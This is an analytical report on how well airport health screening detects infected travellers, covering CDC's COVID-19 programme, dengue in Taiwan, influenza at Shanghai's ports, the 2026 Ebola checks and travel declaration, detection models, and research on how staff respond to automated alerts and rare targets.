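CDC began screening passengers from Wuhan on 17 January 2020 at three airports: Los Angeles, San Francisco and John F. Kennedy in New York. It added travellers from the rest of mainland China in February, and from Iran, the Schengen countries, the United Kingdom and Ireland in March. It added Brazil on 28 May, when the programme reached 15 airports.

Border officers picked out travellers who had been in a listed country in the previous 14 days. Screeners then looked for signs of illness, took each traveller's temperature with a hand-held infrared thermometer, and asked about recent symptoms and any contact with a COVID-19 patient. They could refer a traveller to a medical officer at the airport, who decided whether the person should go to a hospital or clinic. Because screeners relied on hand-held thermometers, observation and questions, the programme is evidence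 about symptom screening in general more than about cameras.

By 13 September, staff had screened 766,044 people and referred 298 of them. Sixteen of the 298 had been in Hubei province and four had reported contact with a patient. The other 278 had symptoms. Health facilities evaluated 40 of those 278 and tested 35. Nine tests were positive, which is about one case for every 85,000 people screened.

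| Sign or symptom | Referred | Tested | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 202 | 28 | 7 |
| Fever reported by the traveller | 113 | 27 | 8 |
| Fever measured at the airport (38 °C or more) | 48 | 15 | 5 |
| Difficulty breathing | 36 | 17 | 2 |

(One person can appear in several rows.)

Only 48 of the 278 had a measured fever, and relying on the thermometer alone would have missed four of the nine cases. Asking about fever identified eight of them. This doesn't contradict the hospital study in which the better cameras outperformed self-report, because the American question covered the previous 24 hours, while the thermometer measured temperature only on arrival.

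The 48 fevers recorded among 766,044 people are also far fewer than the roughly 3,800 expected at the rate found in Christchurch. This is partly because the count included only people whom staff referred, and the Christchurch study took place in the influenza season. A forehead thermometer set to 38 °C would also miss many fevers unless it corrected for cooler skin.

CDC also kept revising its definition of a person who should be investigated, and the number of available tests affected who went on to a hospital, so the same cough could lead to a referral in one month and not in another. Dollard and colleagues acknowledge that staff did not refer everyone with symptoms and that most of the people they did refer were never tested. If all 278 people referred had been tested, and had tested positive at the same rate as the 35 who were, there would have been about 71 cases. That is probably too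 high, because medical officers presumably sent the most suspicious cases for testing. Even 71 cases would be only one in about 10,800 travellers.

The programme had about 750 screeners at its busiest, on 20 March. CDC transferred about $57 million to the Department of Homeland Security for the programme and also paid for its own staff, contractors and equipment. The transfer alone works out at $74 for each traveller and $6.3 million for each case found.

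Part of that money paid for giving every traveller a card advising them to stay at home for 14 days, and for collecting addresses and telephone numbers for state health departments. Of the records that staff wrote by hand, 98% had both a telephone number and an address, compared with 22% of those that airlines sent electronically after the programme ended. But CDC passed on only about 68% of travellers' details, partly because six states with other priorities had declined them. Overstretched health departments could not contact most of the people on the lists.

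CDC stopped the screening on 14 September 2020, and Dollard and colleagues concluded that symptom-based screening was ineffective at detecting cases. People could spread the virus without symptoms, and its symptoms resembled those of many other illnesses.

### Why 9 of 23 is not the sensitivity

CDC also learned of 14 travellers with confirmed COVID-19 whom the screening had not found. Airlines and airport staff reported six of them as ill. CDC learned of the other eight from notices that they had tested positive before travelling. Khaksari and colleagues add these 14 to the nine that screening found and calculate a sensitivity of 39% (9 of 23).

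That figure is wrong because the 23 were neither all the infected people among the 766,044 nor a representative sample of them. An infected passenger was counted only if somebody noticed that they looked ill or passed on a test result, at a time when tests were scarce. CDC had no system for matching the cases that states reported with the lists of screened travellers, so an infected person who landed without symptoms, fell ill a week later and tested positive in Ohio would have been missing from the 23.

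The error makes the programme look more effective than it is, and it grows as record-keeping gets worse, so an agency that never heard about any missed cases would score 100%.

### Following travellers to Colorado

Shaum, Harlow and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 cases reported in Colorado following screening at selected US airports*, checked 8,272 screened travellers bound for Colorado against the state's 60,561 recorded COVID-19 cases from January to July 2020. A computer search on names, birth dates, telephone numbers and addresses produced 949 possible matches. Two investigators checked each one by hand and accepted 80.

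Fourteen of the screened travellers had confirmed COVID-19 that began or was detected within 14 days of arrival. Thirteen of them arrived in March, a rate of one case per 273 travellers screened. From April to July, there was one case among 4,494.

Most of the 14 would have been hard to find with any symptom check. Eight developed symptoms on a known date after arrival, with a median delay of three days. Four others said their symptoms began on the day they arrived. Shaum and colleagues treat these four as cases that screening should have been able to find, though the symptoms may have begun after the travellers left the airport.

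Colorado's figures allow a rough correction of the 39%. If the same share of all 766,044 travellers had been infected, there would have been about 1,300 cases, and the nine that screening found would be 0.7% of them. About 370 of the 1,300 would have had symptoms from the day of arrival, and nine is 2.4% of those. These percentages could be too low, because some of the 14 may have caught the virus after reaching Colorado, or too high, because tests were scarce in March 2020 and people with mild infections often went uncounted. Neither problem is likely to bring the sensitivity close to 39%.

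California received details of 12,061 travellers early in the pandemic and found three cases among them. It stopped using the lists on 17 March.

### Dengue in Taiwan

Taiwan's airports have a much better record. From 2007 to 2010, fever screening found 406 of the 908 known imported dengue cases, or 45%, and the yearly share stayed between 40% and 53%. In four more sets of counts that the review lists from 2013 onwards, covering 85 million travellers, screening found 518 of 1,188 dengue cases (44%) and 5 of 13 Zika cases.

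The disease probably accounts for most of the difference. Dengue usually causes a sudden high fever, so a traveller who is ill on the flight home is likely to have a temperature that a camera can detect. Like the American calculation, Taiwan's 45% counts only known cases, and many dengue infections cause few symptoms and never reach a doctor. But Taiwan's health authorities were looking for dengue after travellers had left the airport, so their list of missed cases is much more complete than CDC's 14.

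Staff flagged about 120 people for each dengue case in 2007–10, so the cameras were useful only because laboratories could identify the one who was infected. The review gives higher shares of correct alerts than these counts imply, including 30.5% to 62.6% for 2003–07. These figures presumably describe people whom doctors had already selected for testing.

Finding half of the cases also helps more with dengue than with influenza. Mosquitoes carry dengue between people, so health workers who know where a patient is staying can try to keep mosquitoes away from the patient and kill those nearby. An influenza patient may already have infected other passengers before reaching the camera.

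Taiwan found one case per 128,000 travellers, fewer than the one per 85,000 found by the programme that CDC abandoned. This rate depends heavily on how common the disease is, so it is not enough on its own to judge whether screening works.

### Influenza at Shanghai's ports

Shanghai's ports found 6,163 people with influenza among 95.6 million arrivals in 2017–19 and 2023–24. Of the 33,118 people with a fever whom laboratories tested, 18.6% had influenza. (The figures for the separate years add up to 200 fewer tests, which hardly changes the percentage.)

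None of the 30 influenza cases in Christchurch had a fever of 37.8 °C or more. This is compatible with Shanghai's result, which covers only travellers who had a fever and so does not show how many infected travellers had none. A port can find thousands of cases and still miss nearly all infected travellers. In Christchurch, 2% of travellers had influenza. If the share among Shanghai's arrivals was only a tenth of that, about 191,000 infected people came through and the ports detected 3% of them.

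The number of cases detected also depends on how many people officers test. They tested 24 of every 100,000 arrivals in 2017–19 and 59 in 2023–24, while influenza cases detected per million arrivals rose from 46 to 110. The share of tests that were positive hardly changed, which the Shanghai team took to mean that the risk of importing influenza had stabilised. That inference is weak, because testing a larger share of arrivals could keep the positive share steady even if the risk had changed.

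This matters little for the programme's purpose, which is surveillance. The Shanghai team wanted to know which influenza viruses were arriving, from where and in which season, and a few thousand samples are enough for that. Cases peaked in both winter and summer because travellers bring influenza from both hemispheres. About two-thirds of the cases in 2024 came from the Western Pacific region. In some years, cases peaked slightly earlier at the ports than in the city.

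Selecting people by fever distorts the sample. Influenza B is less likely to cause a fever, so its share among travellers was probably higher than the 22% recorded in 2024. Testing travellers at random would avoid that bias, but most swabs would be negative.

### Land crossings

Almost all of these records come from airports. Khaksari and colleagues found no strong evidence that mass screening at seaports and land borders delays local transmission.

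The present Ebola outbreak has added little evidence about screening so far, although people have carried the virus overland. CDC's *Continuing the Suspension of the Right to Introduce Certain Persons from Countries* (2026), an order of 12 August, reports that 15 of Uganda's 20 confirmed cases were imported. It doesn't break those 15 down by how they were found, so readers can't tell how many border staff stopped and how many turned up at a hospital. Counts from a land post would in any case leave out people who cross elsewhere.

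### Ebola screening at US airports in 2026

On 18 May 2026, CDC suspended entry for most foreign nationals who had recently been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan. According to CDC's *Enhanced Ebola Airport Screening Begins at Washington-Dulles International Airport* (2026), US citizens and permanent residents could still enter at that stage, but they had to land at Dulles, where staff screened them. Atlanta and Houston joined the list of receiving airports within a week, as Tirrell, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report in *Atlanta, Houston join list of airports that can receive passengers*.

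The checks were much the same as in 2020: travel history, symptoms, a look at the traveller and a temperature reading. Houston's health director expected 100 to 150 people a day across the country, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Houston City Council receives update on enhanced Ebola screening at Bush Airport*, far fewer than the COVID-19 programme's average of nearly 3,200. Staffing was still a strain. WSOC-TV's *Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that CDC asked its own employees to volunteer as screeners.

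Texas Public Radio's *U.S. passengers flying from Ebola-affected countries rerouted* (2026) describes the screening of Michal Ruprecht, a medical student and freelance reporter who was one of the first people to go through it. A CDC official at Dulles pointed a thermometer at his forehead, told him the reading was a bit high and asked if he was nervous, which he was. Two more readings were normal, and after some questions about symptoms, patients and funerals he caught his connecting flight. The screening took 5 to 10 minutes. The next day, he received a text message listing the symptoms of Ebola and what to do if he developed any.

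The text message may be the most useful part of the screening. People infected with Ebola do not spread the virus before symptoms begin, so a traveller who passes the temperature check during the incubation period cannot yet infect anyone. The important thing is that the traveller later recognises the symptoms and calls a health department before going to a crowded clinic. With COVID-19, people were infectious before they felt ill, and far too many of them were arriving for health departments to follow. Following each traveller is feasible when 150 arrive a day, although Virginia's state epidemiologist told Texas Public Radio that it took a "tremendous amount of work".

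In its August order, CDC wrote that screening is unlikely to detect infected travellers without symptoms, and gave the example of a doctor who caught the virus while treating patients in the DRC and was diagnosed only after arriving in France. The checks at Entebbe also missed the patients identified in Kenya and Nigeria in October. The authorities later put 44 people connected with the Nigerian case on a no-fly list, according to *US Announces New Travel Requirement International Air Passengers, Discloses Start Date* (2026).

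According to the same order, limiting arrivals has helped officials identify travellers with symptoms quickly and assess exposures in more detail. The order doesn't include the number of travellers screened, referred or tested, so nobody outside the agency can check this claim. Outlook India's *US Makes Ebola Attestation Mandatory for Air Travellers From November 3* (2026) reports that the United States had no confirmed case linked to the outbreak by late October. The entry ban, the screening and the small number of infected people who have flown could each explain this.

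Other governments have relied less on detection. Between 30 May and 29 August, Canada quarantined travellers without symptoms for 21 days if they came from the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Immigration : les Etats-Unis imposent une attestation à cause d'Ebola* (2026). The United Arab Emirates refuses entry to people who have been in those countries in the past 21 days. Neither measure depends on the traveller having a fever, but both burden healthy travellers far more than a temperature check does.

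### The declaration required from 3 November

In July, the United States extended its entry ban on people who had recently been in the DRC to include US citizens. Under CDC guidance, they should spend 21 days outside the DRC before flying home, and a stopover at an airport there counts as a visit. US citizens returning from Uganda or South Sudan still have to land at a designated airport for screening, as Travel Noire's *Flying To The US?* (2026) explains.

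An order signed on 22 October went further. From 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 3 November, everyone flying to the United States from any country must declare that they have not been in the DRC in the past 21 days. Airlines must collect the declarations, keep them for at least 42 days and refuse to board anyone who doesn't provide one. According to El Cronista's *Under a U.S. order, airlines will require a new mandatory declaration* (2026), a false statement can bring a fine or prison, and the order runs until 18 December unless CDC changes it. El Cronista's later *By CDC order, the US imposed a new travel requirement* (2026) confirms that the requirement took effect on time. Neither CDC nor the airlines appear to have published any results.

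The airlines object to the scale. They expect to collect declarations from more than 10 million travellers a month at a cost of millions of dollars, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Airline Groups Urge US CDC to Reconsider Ebola Declaration Requirements* (2026). Airlines for America, which represents the large US carriers, noted that fewer than 25,000 of about 130 million air passengers in 2025, or fewer than 1 in 5,200, had a connection to the DRC. At that rate, airlines would collect roughly 15 million declarations over the order's six and a half weeks to reach perhaps 3,000 people with such a connection, and the existing ban must have greatly reduced that number.

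The argument for the declaration is that a ticket doesn't always show where someone has been. In May, a flight from Paris to Detroit had to divert to Montreal because a Congolese passenger had boarded in error. A person who travels on two separate tickets may not show up in an airline's records. The declaration collects travel history directly from the passenger but, like the UK's locator form, relies on honest answers.

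The Straits Times' *Airline groups urge US CDC to reconsider Ebola declaration requirements* also reports an objection from the International Air Transport Association, another airline group. The association argued that if the risk justifies questioning every air passenger in the world, it is odd to leave out people who arrive by sea or land.

### Deterrence, reassurance and show

Supporters of screening can reply that its main effect is not recorded, because sick people who know about the checks stay at home. Dollard and colleagues suggest that travel notices, entry restrictions and the activities at airports might together have reduced COVID-19 early in the pandemic, partly by discouraging people with symptoms from travelling.

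A programme would record no cases if it persuaded every sick traveller to stay at home, or if it missed every one who travelled. Telling the two apart would take outside evidence, such as a rise in cancelled bookings after an announcement, or less illness among passengers on screened routes than on similar unscreened ones. CDC had no such comparison in 2020.

The limited evidence suggests that screening deters only some ill travellers at best. The four Colorado travellers who had symptoms on the day they arrived may already have felt ill when they set out, in which case they flew anyway. The patient later identified in Kenya reportedly took paracetamol and flew through Entebbe, where anyone following the news would have expected a temperature check. In the US programme, staff referred only four of 766,044 people for contact with a COVID-19 patient. Many travellers would not have known about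 such a contact, but some who did presumably kept quiet.

Deterrence must also depend on what people stand to lose. A traveller with a cough in 2020 risked a delay and perhaps a test. A person who lies on the 2026 declaration risks prison, and someone who truthfully reports a recent stay in the DRC can't board. The declaration can do little except deter people, and nobody has measured how well it does so.

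Whether screening reassures the public is harder still to assess. In May, Houston officials presented the screening to the city council and said that there was no cause for panic and that World Cup visitors need not worry. That may have calmed people, but neither the Houston report nor the programme records include any measure of public feeling. Screening can also reassure people wrongly. Someone who takes a normal reading as proof of health may be slower to act on a headache a week later, so the card or text message that goes with the check is important.

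CDC's own 2020 assessment of screening supports critics who call it a show, but the agency brought back much the same checks less than six years later. Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, makes a related complaint about the 2026 travel restrictions, saying they cannot stop the outbreak.

The charge is strongest against the later months of the COVID-19 screening, when the virus was spreading widely inside the United States and Colorado could link almost none of its cases to screened travellers. The Ebola checks at US airports are easier to defend because they involve few people, concern a disease that spreads only after symptoms begin, and give health departments a way to reach each traveller for 21 days. The universal declaration is the hardest to justify on the available figures. CDC could strengthen the case for it by publishing how many people airlines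 have turned away because of the declaration, and how many of those the existing itinerary checks would have missed.

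## What mathematical models say screening can catch

Nobody can tell from programme records what share of infected travellers screening catches, so modellers start from what doctors know about an infection, such as how long people carry it before they fall ill. They then calculate how many infected travellers would have anything to detect when checked.

### The basic formula

Gostic, Kucharski and Lloyd-Smith (2015), in *Effectiveness of traveller screening for emerging pathogens is shaped by epidemiology*, sort infected travellers into four groups: those with a fever, those who know they may have been exposed, those with both, and those with neither. A scanner can find only people with a fever, and a questionnaire only people who know of their exposure. Neither can find anyone in the fourth group. The share of infected travellers detected is therefore:

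Share detected = (share with detectable symptoms × scanner sensitivity) + share caught only by questions

The share of infected travellers with detectable symptoms depends on how many have finished the incubation period and how many infections ever cause those symptoms. The share caught only by questions is the share the scanner missed, multiplied by the proportion who know they were exposed and the proportion of those who admit it.

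Suppose people fall ill five days after infection and become too ill to travel five days after that. If they are equally likely to fly on any of those ten days, half of infected travellers are past the incubation period. Suppose also that 80% of infections cause a fever, the scanner detects 70% of fevers, 20% of infected travellers know they were exposed, and a quarter of those say so when asked. Then 40% of infected travellers have a fever at the check, and the scanner catches 28% of all infected travellers. The questions catch 5% of the remaining 72%, which brings the total to about 32%.

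The table below changes one of these invented inputs at a time.

| Scenario | Have a fever at the check | Caught | Caught with a perfect scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 40% | 32% | 43% |
| Check after a 12-hour flight instead of before it | 44% | 34% | 47% |
| Incubation period of 2 days | 57% | 43% | 59% |
| Incubation period of 8 days | 31% | 25% | 34% |
| Half of infections never cause a fever | 25% | 22% | 29% |
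| New infections double every 5 days | 27% | 23% | 30% |

The last row shows the effect of a growing epidemic. If new infections double every five days, twice as many people caught the virus in the past five days as in the five days before, so only a third of infected travellers are past the incubation period, instead of half. Screening therefore works worst while an outbreak is growing, which is usually when governments introduce it.

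A long flight helps arrival screening a little, because someone who falls ill on board has no fever at departure but may have one on arrival. The effect is small because twelve hours is a small part of a ten-day infection.

Even a scanner that detects every fever catches fewer than 60% of infected travellers in every row. Most of the people it misses have a normal temperature, so a more accurate reading doesn't help.

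### Two models of COVID-19 screening

*Effectiveness of airport screening at detecting travellers infected with novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (Quilty, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) simulated 100 infected people planning a 12-hour flight. The model assumed that incubation averaged 5.2 days and that the time from first symptoms to hospital admission averaged 9.1 days. It also assumed that 17% of infections caused no symptoms and that scanners at both airports detected 86% of fevers.

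Exit screening caught 44 of the 100 (95% confidence interval 33 to 56), entry screening caught 9 more (2 to 16), and 46 (36 to 58) got through. These figures replace a preliminary estimate on LSHTM's website, *How effective is thermal scanning at airports?*, in which 42 got through. With no exit screening, entry screening alone caught 53 (35 to 72). That is as many as both checks caught together, which is odd because a second check should catch some people the first missed.

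The basic formula gives almost the same answer for exit screening. An infected person spends 9.1 of 14.3 days, or 64%, past the incubation period and still able to travel. Multiplying this by the share of infected people with symptoms (83%) and the scanner's sensitivity (86%) gives a detection rate of 45%. A perfect scanner would raise the rate only to 53%.

Quilty and colleagues also considered a case in which every infection caused symptoms and the scanner missed no fevers. Even then, screening would catch more than 90% of infected travellers only if the incubation period were about a tenth as long as the time from first symptoms to severe illness. In their main scenario, it was more than half as long.

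Some of the model's inputs favored screening. The 86% comes from the seven fevers in Christchurch, at a threshold low enough to give many false alerts. The 17% comes from a single family in which one of six infected people had no symptoms. The model also assumed that infected travelers were equally likely to depart at any point in their infection, which suits a stable epidemic, but the outbreak in China was still growing.

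Gostic, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated effectiveness of symptom and risk screening*, considered both a growing and a stable epidemic. They ran 1,000 simulations of 30 infected travellers each, drawing the uncertain inputs from a range every time. For example, scanner sensitivity varied from 60 to 90%, and the share of exposed travellers who admitted their exposure varied from 5 to 25%.

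In a growing epidemic, with checks at departure and arrival and only 5% of infections too mild to cause a fever or cough, screening caught a median of 30% of infected travellers (95% interval 10 to 53%). Nearly two-thirds had nothing that either check could find. If half of infections were that mild and the only check was at departure, screening caught about one in ten. In a stable epidemic with 25% of infections that mild, arrival screening alone caught about a third (17 to 53%) and both checks together caught nearly half (23 to 63%). The figure for both checks is close to Quilty and colleagues' result, so much of the apparent disagreement between the papers comes from whether the modelled epidemic is growing.

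Early case reports are consistent with this. Gostic and colleagues found 104 imported cases with known dates of both travel and first symptoms. Of these travellers, 75 fell ill after the day they travelled, 15 on that day and only 14 before it.

Both models leave out false alerts, so they show how much screening might catch but not whether it is worth doing. *Cochrane corner*, a summary of a systematic review, rates the modelling evidence on airport symptom screening as low-certainty and notes that no modelling study reported on harms.

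### Why a better test does not remove the limit

A laboratory test can find an infection before symptoms appear. In *A fundamental limit to the effectiveness of traveller screening with molecular tests*, Bubar, Middleton and colleagues (2025) modelled the best version of such testing they could justify, in which every departing traveller takes a test as sensitive as a laboratory PCR test, the result is instant and nobody evades testing. The model also assumes that the epidemic is growing at the place of departure.

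Such a test still misses people infected very recently, because the virus has to multiply before any test can detect it. These travellers matter most because they will spend their whole infectious period at the destination. Someone near the end of an infection is easy to detect but will infect few others.

A test can catch a larger share of infected travellers than the share of transmission it prevents. As a simplified example, suppose infected people are equally likely to travel at any time in the ten days after infection, test positive from day 2, and are infectious at a constant level from day 2 to day 8. The test catches 80% of them. But those it misses have all of their infectiousness left, while those who travel between days 2 and 8 have half left on average and those who travel later have none. The test therefore prevents only 60% of the infections these travellers would cause after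 the flight. Bubar and colleagues found a similar gap between travellers caught and transmission prevented.

| Infection | Infected travellers caught | Later transmission prevented | Average delay to an outbreak | Chance of at least a week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza A | 70.9% | 59.8% | 11.1 days | 57.6% |
| COVID-19 | 47.8% | 40.2% | 4.8 days | 23.4% |
| Ebola | 10.5% | 9.7% | 3.5 days | 9.3% |
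| SARS | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.4 days | 1.4% |

The COVID-19 figure has some support from outside the model. Bubar and colleagues cite an estimate of 52% from testing at US airports in 2022.

PCR screening works poorly for SARS because the test detects the infection late. In the first days of illness, 50 to 80% of patients tested negative on nose and throat samples, so temperature screening could catch some people whom PCR would miss. Data on how each virus builds up in the body are also limited, except for COVID-19.

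Screening can catch people infected in the past day or two only if the test works within hours of infection or a quarantine lasts long enough for the infection to become detectable. Bubar and colleagues therefore recommend quarantine with repeated tests.

### How much time screening buys

If the number of infected arrivals is growing exponentially, catching half of them delays an outbreak by roughly one doubling time. If the number doubles every three days, catching half delays the outbreak by three days, and catching 30% delays it by a day and a half. Delaying it by a month would require catching 99.9%.

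Chance matters more when few infected people are travelling. Gostic and colleagues simulated COVID-19 screening in a growing epidemic. The probability of catching both of the first two infected travellers was between 2 and 11%, depending on the scenario, and the probability of catching all of the first three was never above 4%. In every scenario, screening missed the first infected traveller in more than half of the simulations.

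The simulations behind the averages in the table above varied similarly. In over half of the Ebola simulations, screening caused no delay. The Ebola figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because Bubar and colleagues assumed far fewer infected travellers and counted even one transmission at the destination as an outbreak.

These results cast further doubt on the 35-country comparison that suggested entry screening delayed influenza by one to two weeks in 2009. In the model, an instant test given to every traveller delays influenza A by 11 days on average, but the national programmes of 2009 found only about 6% of their known cases.

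### Predictions and recorded yields

Gostic and colleagues compared their 2015 model with what arrival screening had actually found.

| Programme | Predicted share caught | Recorded share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney, influenza, 2009 | 32% (20 to 46%) | 7% (1 to 18%) |
| Auckland, influenza, 2009 | 6% (2 to 16%) | 6% (2 to 14%) |
| US and UK, Ebola, 2014–15 | about 50% | 0 of 3 |

The match in Auckland is weak evidence for the model, because Gostic and colleagues used the Auckland and Sydney results to estimate one of its inputs, the share of exposed travellers who admit their exposure. They assumed that 25% of infected passengers knew of their exposure. Auckland's questionnaire found 4 of 69 cases, so on that assumption about a quarter of those who knew said so. Putting that quarter back into the model was bound to give roughly 6%. A quarter is also an upper estimate, because if more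 passengers knew of their exposure, a smaller share of them were honest.

Sydney also screened for fever, and the assumed fever rate probably explains much of the gap between the predicted and recorded results. The 2015 model drew on patient studies in which 67 to 89% of people with pandemic influenza had a fever. Among the nine pandemic cases found at Narita, 22% had one. Using that rate would cut the Sydney prediction from 32% to roughly 13%, which is within the range of the recorded result.

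The models also assume that an infected person is as likely to fly on the third day of a fever as on the day before it began. If half of the feverish people in the starting example stayed at home, screening would catch 22% of the remaining infected travellers instead of 32%, but a fifth of all infected travellers would never have reached the airport. A low yield can therefore partly reflect sick people staying at home. The same effect appears in Bubar and colleagues' results for Ebola, where the average delay rises from 3.5 to 7.9 days if illness doesn't stop people travelling.

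*Assessment of fever screening at airports in detecting domestic passengers* gives a later comparison from Okinawa, Japan. At least 122 people with COVID-19 arrived at Okinawa's airports between May 2020 and March 2021, and fever screening identified 10 suspected cases, or at most 8.2% (4.0 to 14.6%). If the scanners detected 70% of fevers, no more than about 12% of the infected arrivals had a fever. The American COVID-19 programme probably had an even lower yield.

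The three Ebola cases are too few to refute a prediction of 50%, and one of them landed before the United States had begun entry screening. In *The risk of global Ebola virus spread is low*, van Zandvoort, Procter and colleagues (2026) traced every known case outside Africa up to May 2026. They found four people who had travelled on commercial flights without a diagnosis, and classed all four as having no detectable symptoms at the checks. One of them, a British nurse, began to feel feverish on the flight home but had six normal temperature readings at Heathrow.

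Three of the four were health workers returning from the outbreak, so they presumably knew of their exposure. In the 2015 model, anyone who reports exposure counts as caught. A real programme may let such a person go home with instructions to monitor their temperature. Van Zandvoort and colleagues attribute the three health workers' rapid isolation to those instructions.

### Models of the 2026 Ebola outbreak

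No published model appears to estimate what share of infected travellers this year's screening catches. Most models of the present outbreak concern its size and where it might spread. A 17 June overview by ECDC (2026) cites one estimate that true infections were 3 to 10 times the reported number. In another model, Rwanda, Tanzania and Kenya had the highest risk of an imported case. EPIcx Lab (2026) modelled spread by air and expected broad travel restrictions to cause only limited delays.

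In the 2015 model, Ebola has an incubation period of 9.1 days, patients go to hospital 5 days after symptoms start, and 87% of patients have a fever. By a rough calculation from these inputs, a scanner with 70% sensitivity would catch about 22% of infected travellers at departure in a stable epidemic, and a perfect scanner would catch about 31%. Both percentages would be lower in a growing epidemic. The inputs come from earlier outbreaks, mostly of a different strain.

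ECDC estimated in its June model that one in every 24,000 people travelling from the two worst-affected provinces to Europe would be infected (90% uncertainty interval 13,000 to 54,000). If 0.5% of those people had a fever for some other reason, as in Christchurch, a perfect thermometer would flag about 120 of them for each infected traveller. The infected traveller would probably not have a fever, so there would be nearly 400 false alerts for each infected person caught. Malaria is common in the region, so the real number could be higher.

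ECDC assumed that people with early symptoms, such as fever and aches, are only 10% less likely to travel than healthy people, and that those with later symptoms, such as vomiting, are 90% less likely. It had no data for either figure and chose both to be pessimistic. Recent cases show why these assumptions matter. *An imported case of Bundibugyo virus infection, France, June 2026* (Mailhe, Pannetier and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who developed fatigue, nausea and headaches on the way home, none of which a thermal camera measures. *Kenya prepared for Ebola. It still slipped through* (Princewill, 2026) reports that the patient found in Kenya in October had been ill for weeks. If he was already ill when he flew, as his reported use of paracetamol suggests, he may have travelled at a stage when patients in the 2015 model are assumed to be in hospital.

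## Experiments on how people respond to automated alerts

In the models, a traveller counts as caught once a scanner flags them, but staff still have to act on the alert. If a camera flags 90% of feverish travellers and staff follow up a random half of its alerts, the checkpoint catches 45% of those travellers. Psychologists have studied how people respond to alarms and automated advice in laboratories, driving simulators, hospitals and offices, but have rarely studied port health officers.

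### Compliance and reliance

People who work with an alert system can err by acting on a false alert or by relaxing because no alert came. Researchers use the term compliance for responding when the system alerts, and reliance for refraining from action when it is silent. An officer who stops every flagged traveller complies fully, and one who never looks up until the camera beeps relies fully on the system.

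Both terms describe only what people do, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that this behaviour need not reflect trust. An officer may trust the camera and still let a flagged traveller through because the queue is long.

*A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* gives a stricter definition of compliance, taken from research on reminders for doctors:

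P(action | action needed, system in use) > P(action | action needed, no system)

Suppose nurses recheck 20% of feverish travellers when they have to pick them out by eye. If they recheck 70% when a camera is running, the camera has produced compliance. If they recheck only 10%, it has produced reactance, meaning that it made them less likely to do what was needed. This definition of compliance ignores responses to false alerts. Since most border alerts are false, the broader meaning, which includes those responses, is more useful for screening.

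False alerts mainly weaken compliance, because people discover them when they respond. People discover missed cases after the system has given no alert, so these mainly weaken reliance. The two effects are not fully separate, because someone who decides that a device is useless may stop trusting it whether or not it gives an alert.

Border staff can usually learn about false alerts but not about the fevers the camera misses. In the first worked example, they would find about 56 false alerts for every correct one, most of them within minutes. Staff may therefore come to doubt the alerts but still trust that unflagged travellers have no fever. That is nearly always true, since only one of about 9,500 unflagged travellers in the example had a fever. But a camera that was switched off would also be right for 99.9% of travellers, so a long run of shifts with no known misses is no evidence that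 the camera works.

### When most alarms are false

Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds low so that the system misses few dangerous events. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how most alarms are false as a result, and how people respond to them more slowly and less often. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect.

Hospital wards are probably the closest comparison with fever screening, because their alarms also concern vital signs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 nursing studies of alerts from monitors that patients wear. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Frequent false alerts interrupted nurses and led some to ignore alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse. Some staff switched the alarms off.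 The negative effects also included extra work and interruptions, so the 30 studies don't all show that nurses stopped responding.

Experiments on drivers are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested warning sounds for road hazards. In the first experiment, the system sometimes missed hazards. In the second, it also gave false alarms, and participants ignored the sounds whether the system was fairly reliable or very unreliable. Earlier simulator studies had found that compliance falls as false alarms increase, but two others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

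These results do not give a rate at which a port health officer would stop responding. They may disagree partly because checking an alert takes more time and effort in some jobs than in others. A driver has a second or two to decide whether to brake, and a nurse may have to walk to another room. An officer who only has to point a second thermometer at someone has less reason to ignore an alert, at least while the queue is short.

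### When the target is rare

Staff also look for illness themselves, and they assess how flagged travellers look and what they say. The travellers they are looking for are rare, and people are more likely to miss rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to find a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. When tools were rare, they also decided much sooner that a picture contained none.

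Wolfe's group found a similar effect in 2007 with realistic X-ray images of luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a later study that used data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items, 30 of them extremely rare.

| Task | Share of common targets missed | Share of rare targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in cluttered pictures | 7% (target in 50% of pictures) | 30% (target in 1%) |
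| X-ray images of luggage | 20% (target in 50% of bags) | 46% (target in 2%) |
| Baggage-screening game | 8% (each item appears more than 1% of the time) | 73% (each item appears less than 0.15% of the time) |

Professional training doesn't prevent the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just qualified to screen bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners looked at five sets of X-rays, with weapons common in the fourth set and rare in the others. They detected weapons better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

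The cause is mainly a change in how much evidence people want before they call something a target. Signal detection theory separates this criterion from sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell targets from other things. (This differs from a test's sensitivity, the share of cases it flags.) Imagine a screener who misses 16% of targets and wrongly flags 16% of everything else. If the screener raises the criterion by half a standard deviation, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 7%, even though the screener's eyesight and skill have not changed.

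Raising the criterion makes sense if the screener wants to be right as often as possible. Among 10,000 people with 100 targets, the lower criterion gives 16 misses and about 1,570 false alarms, and the higher one gives 31 misses and about 660. The screener makes far fewer mistakes overall but misses nearly twice as many targets. Telling screeners to "be accurate" could therefore lead them to miss more targets.

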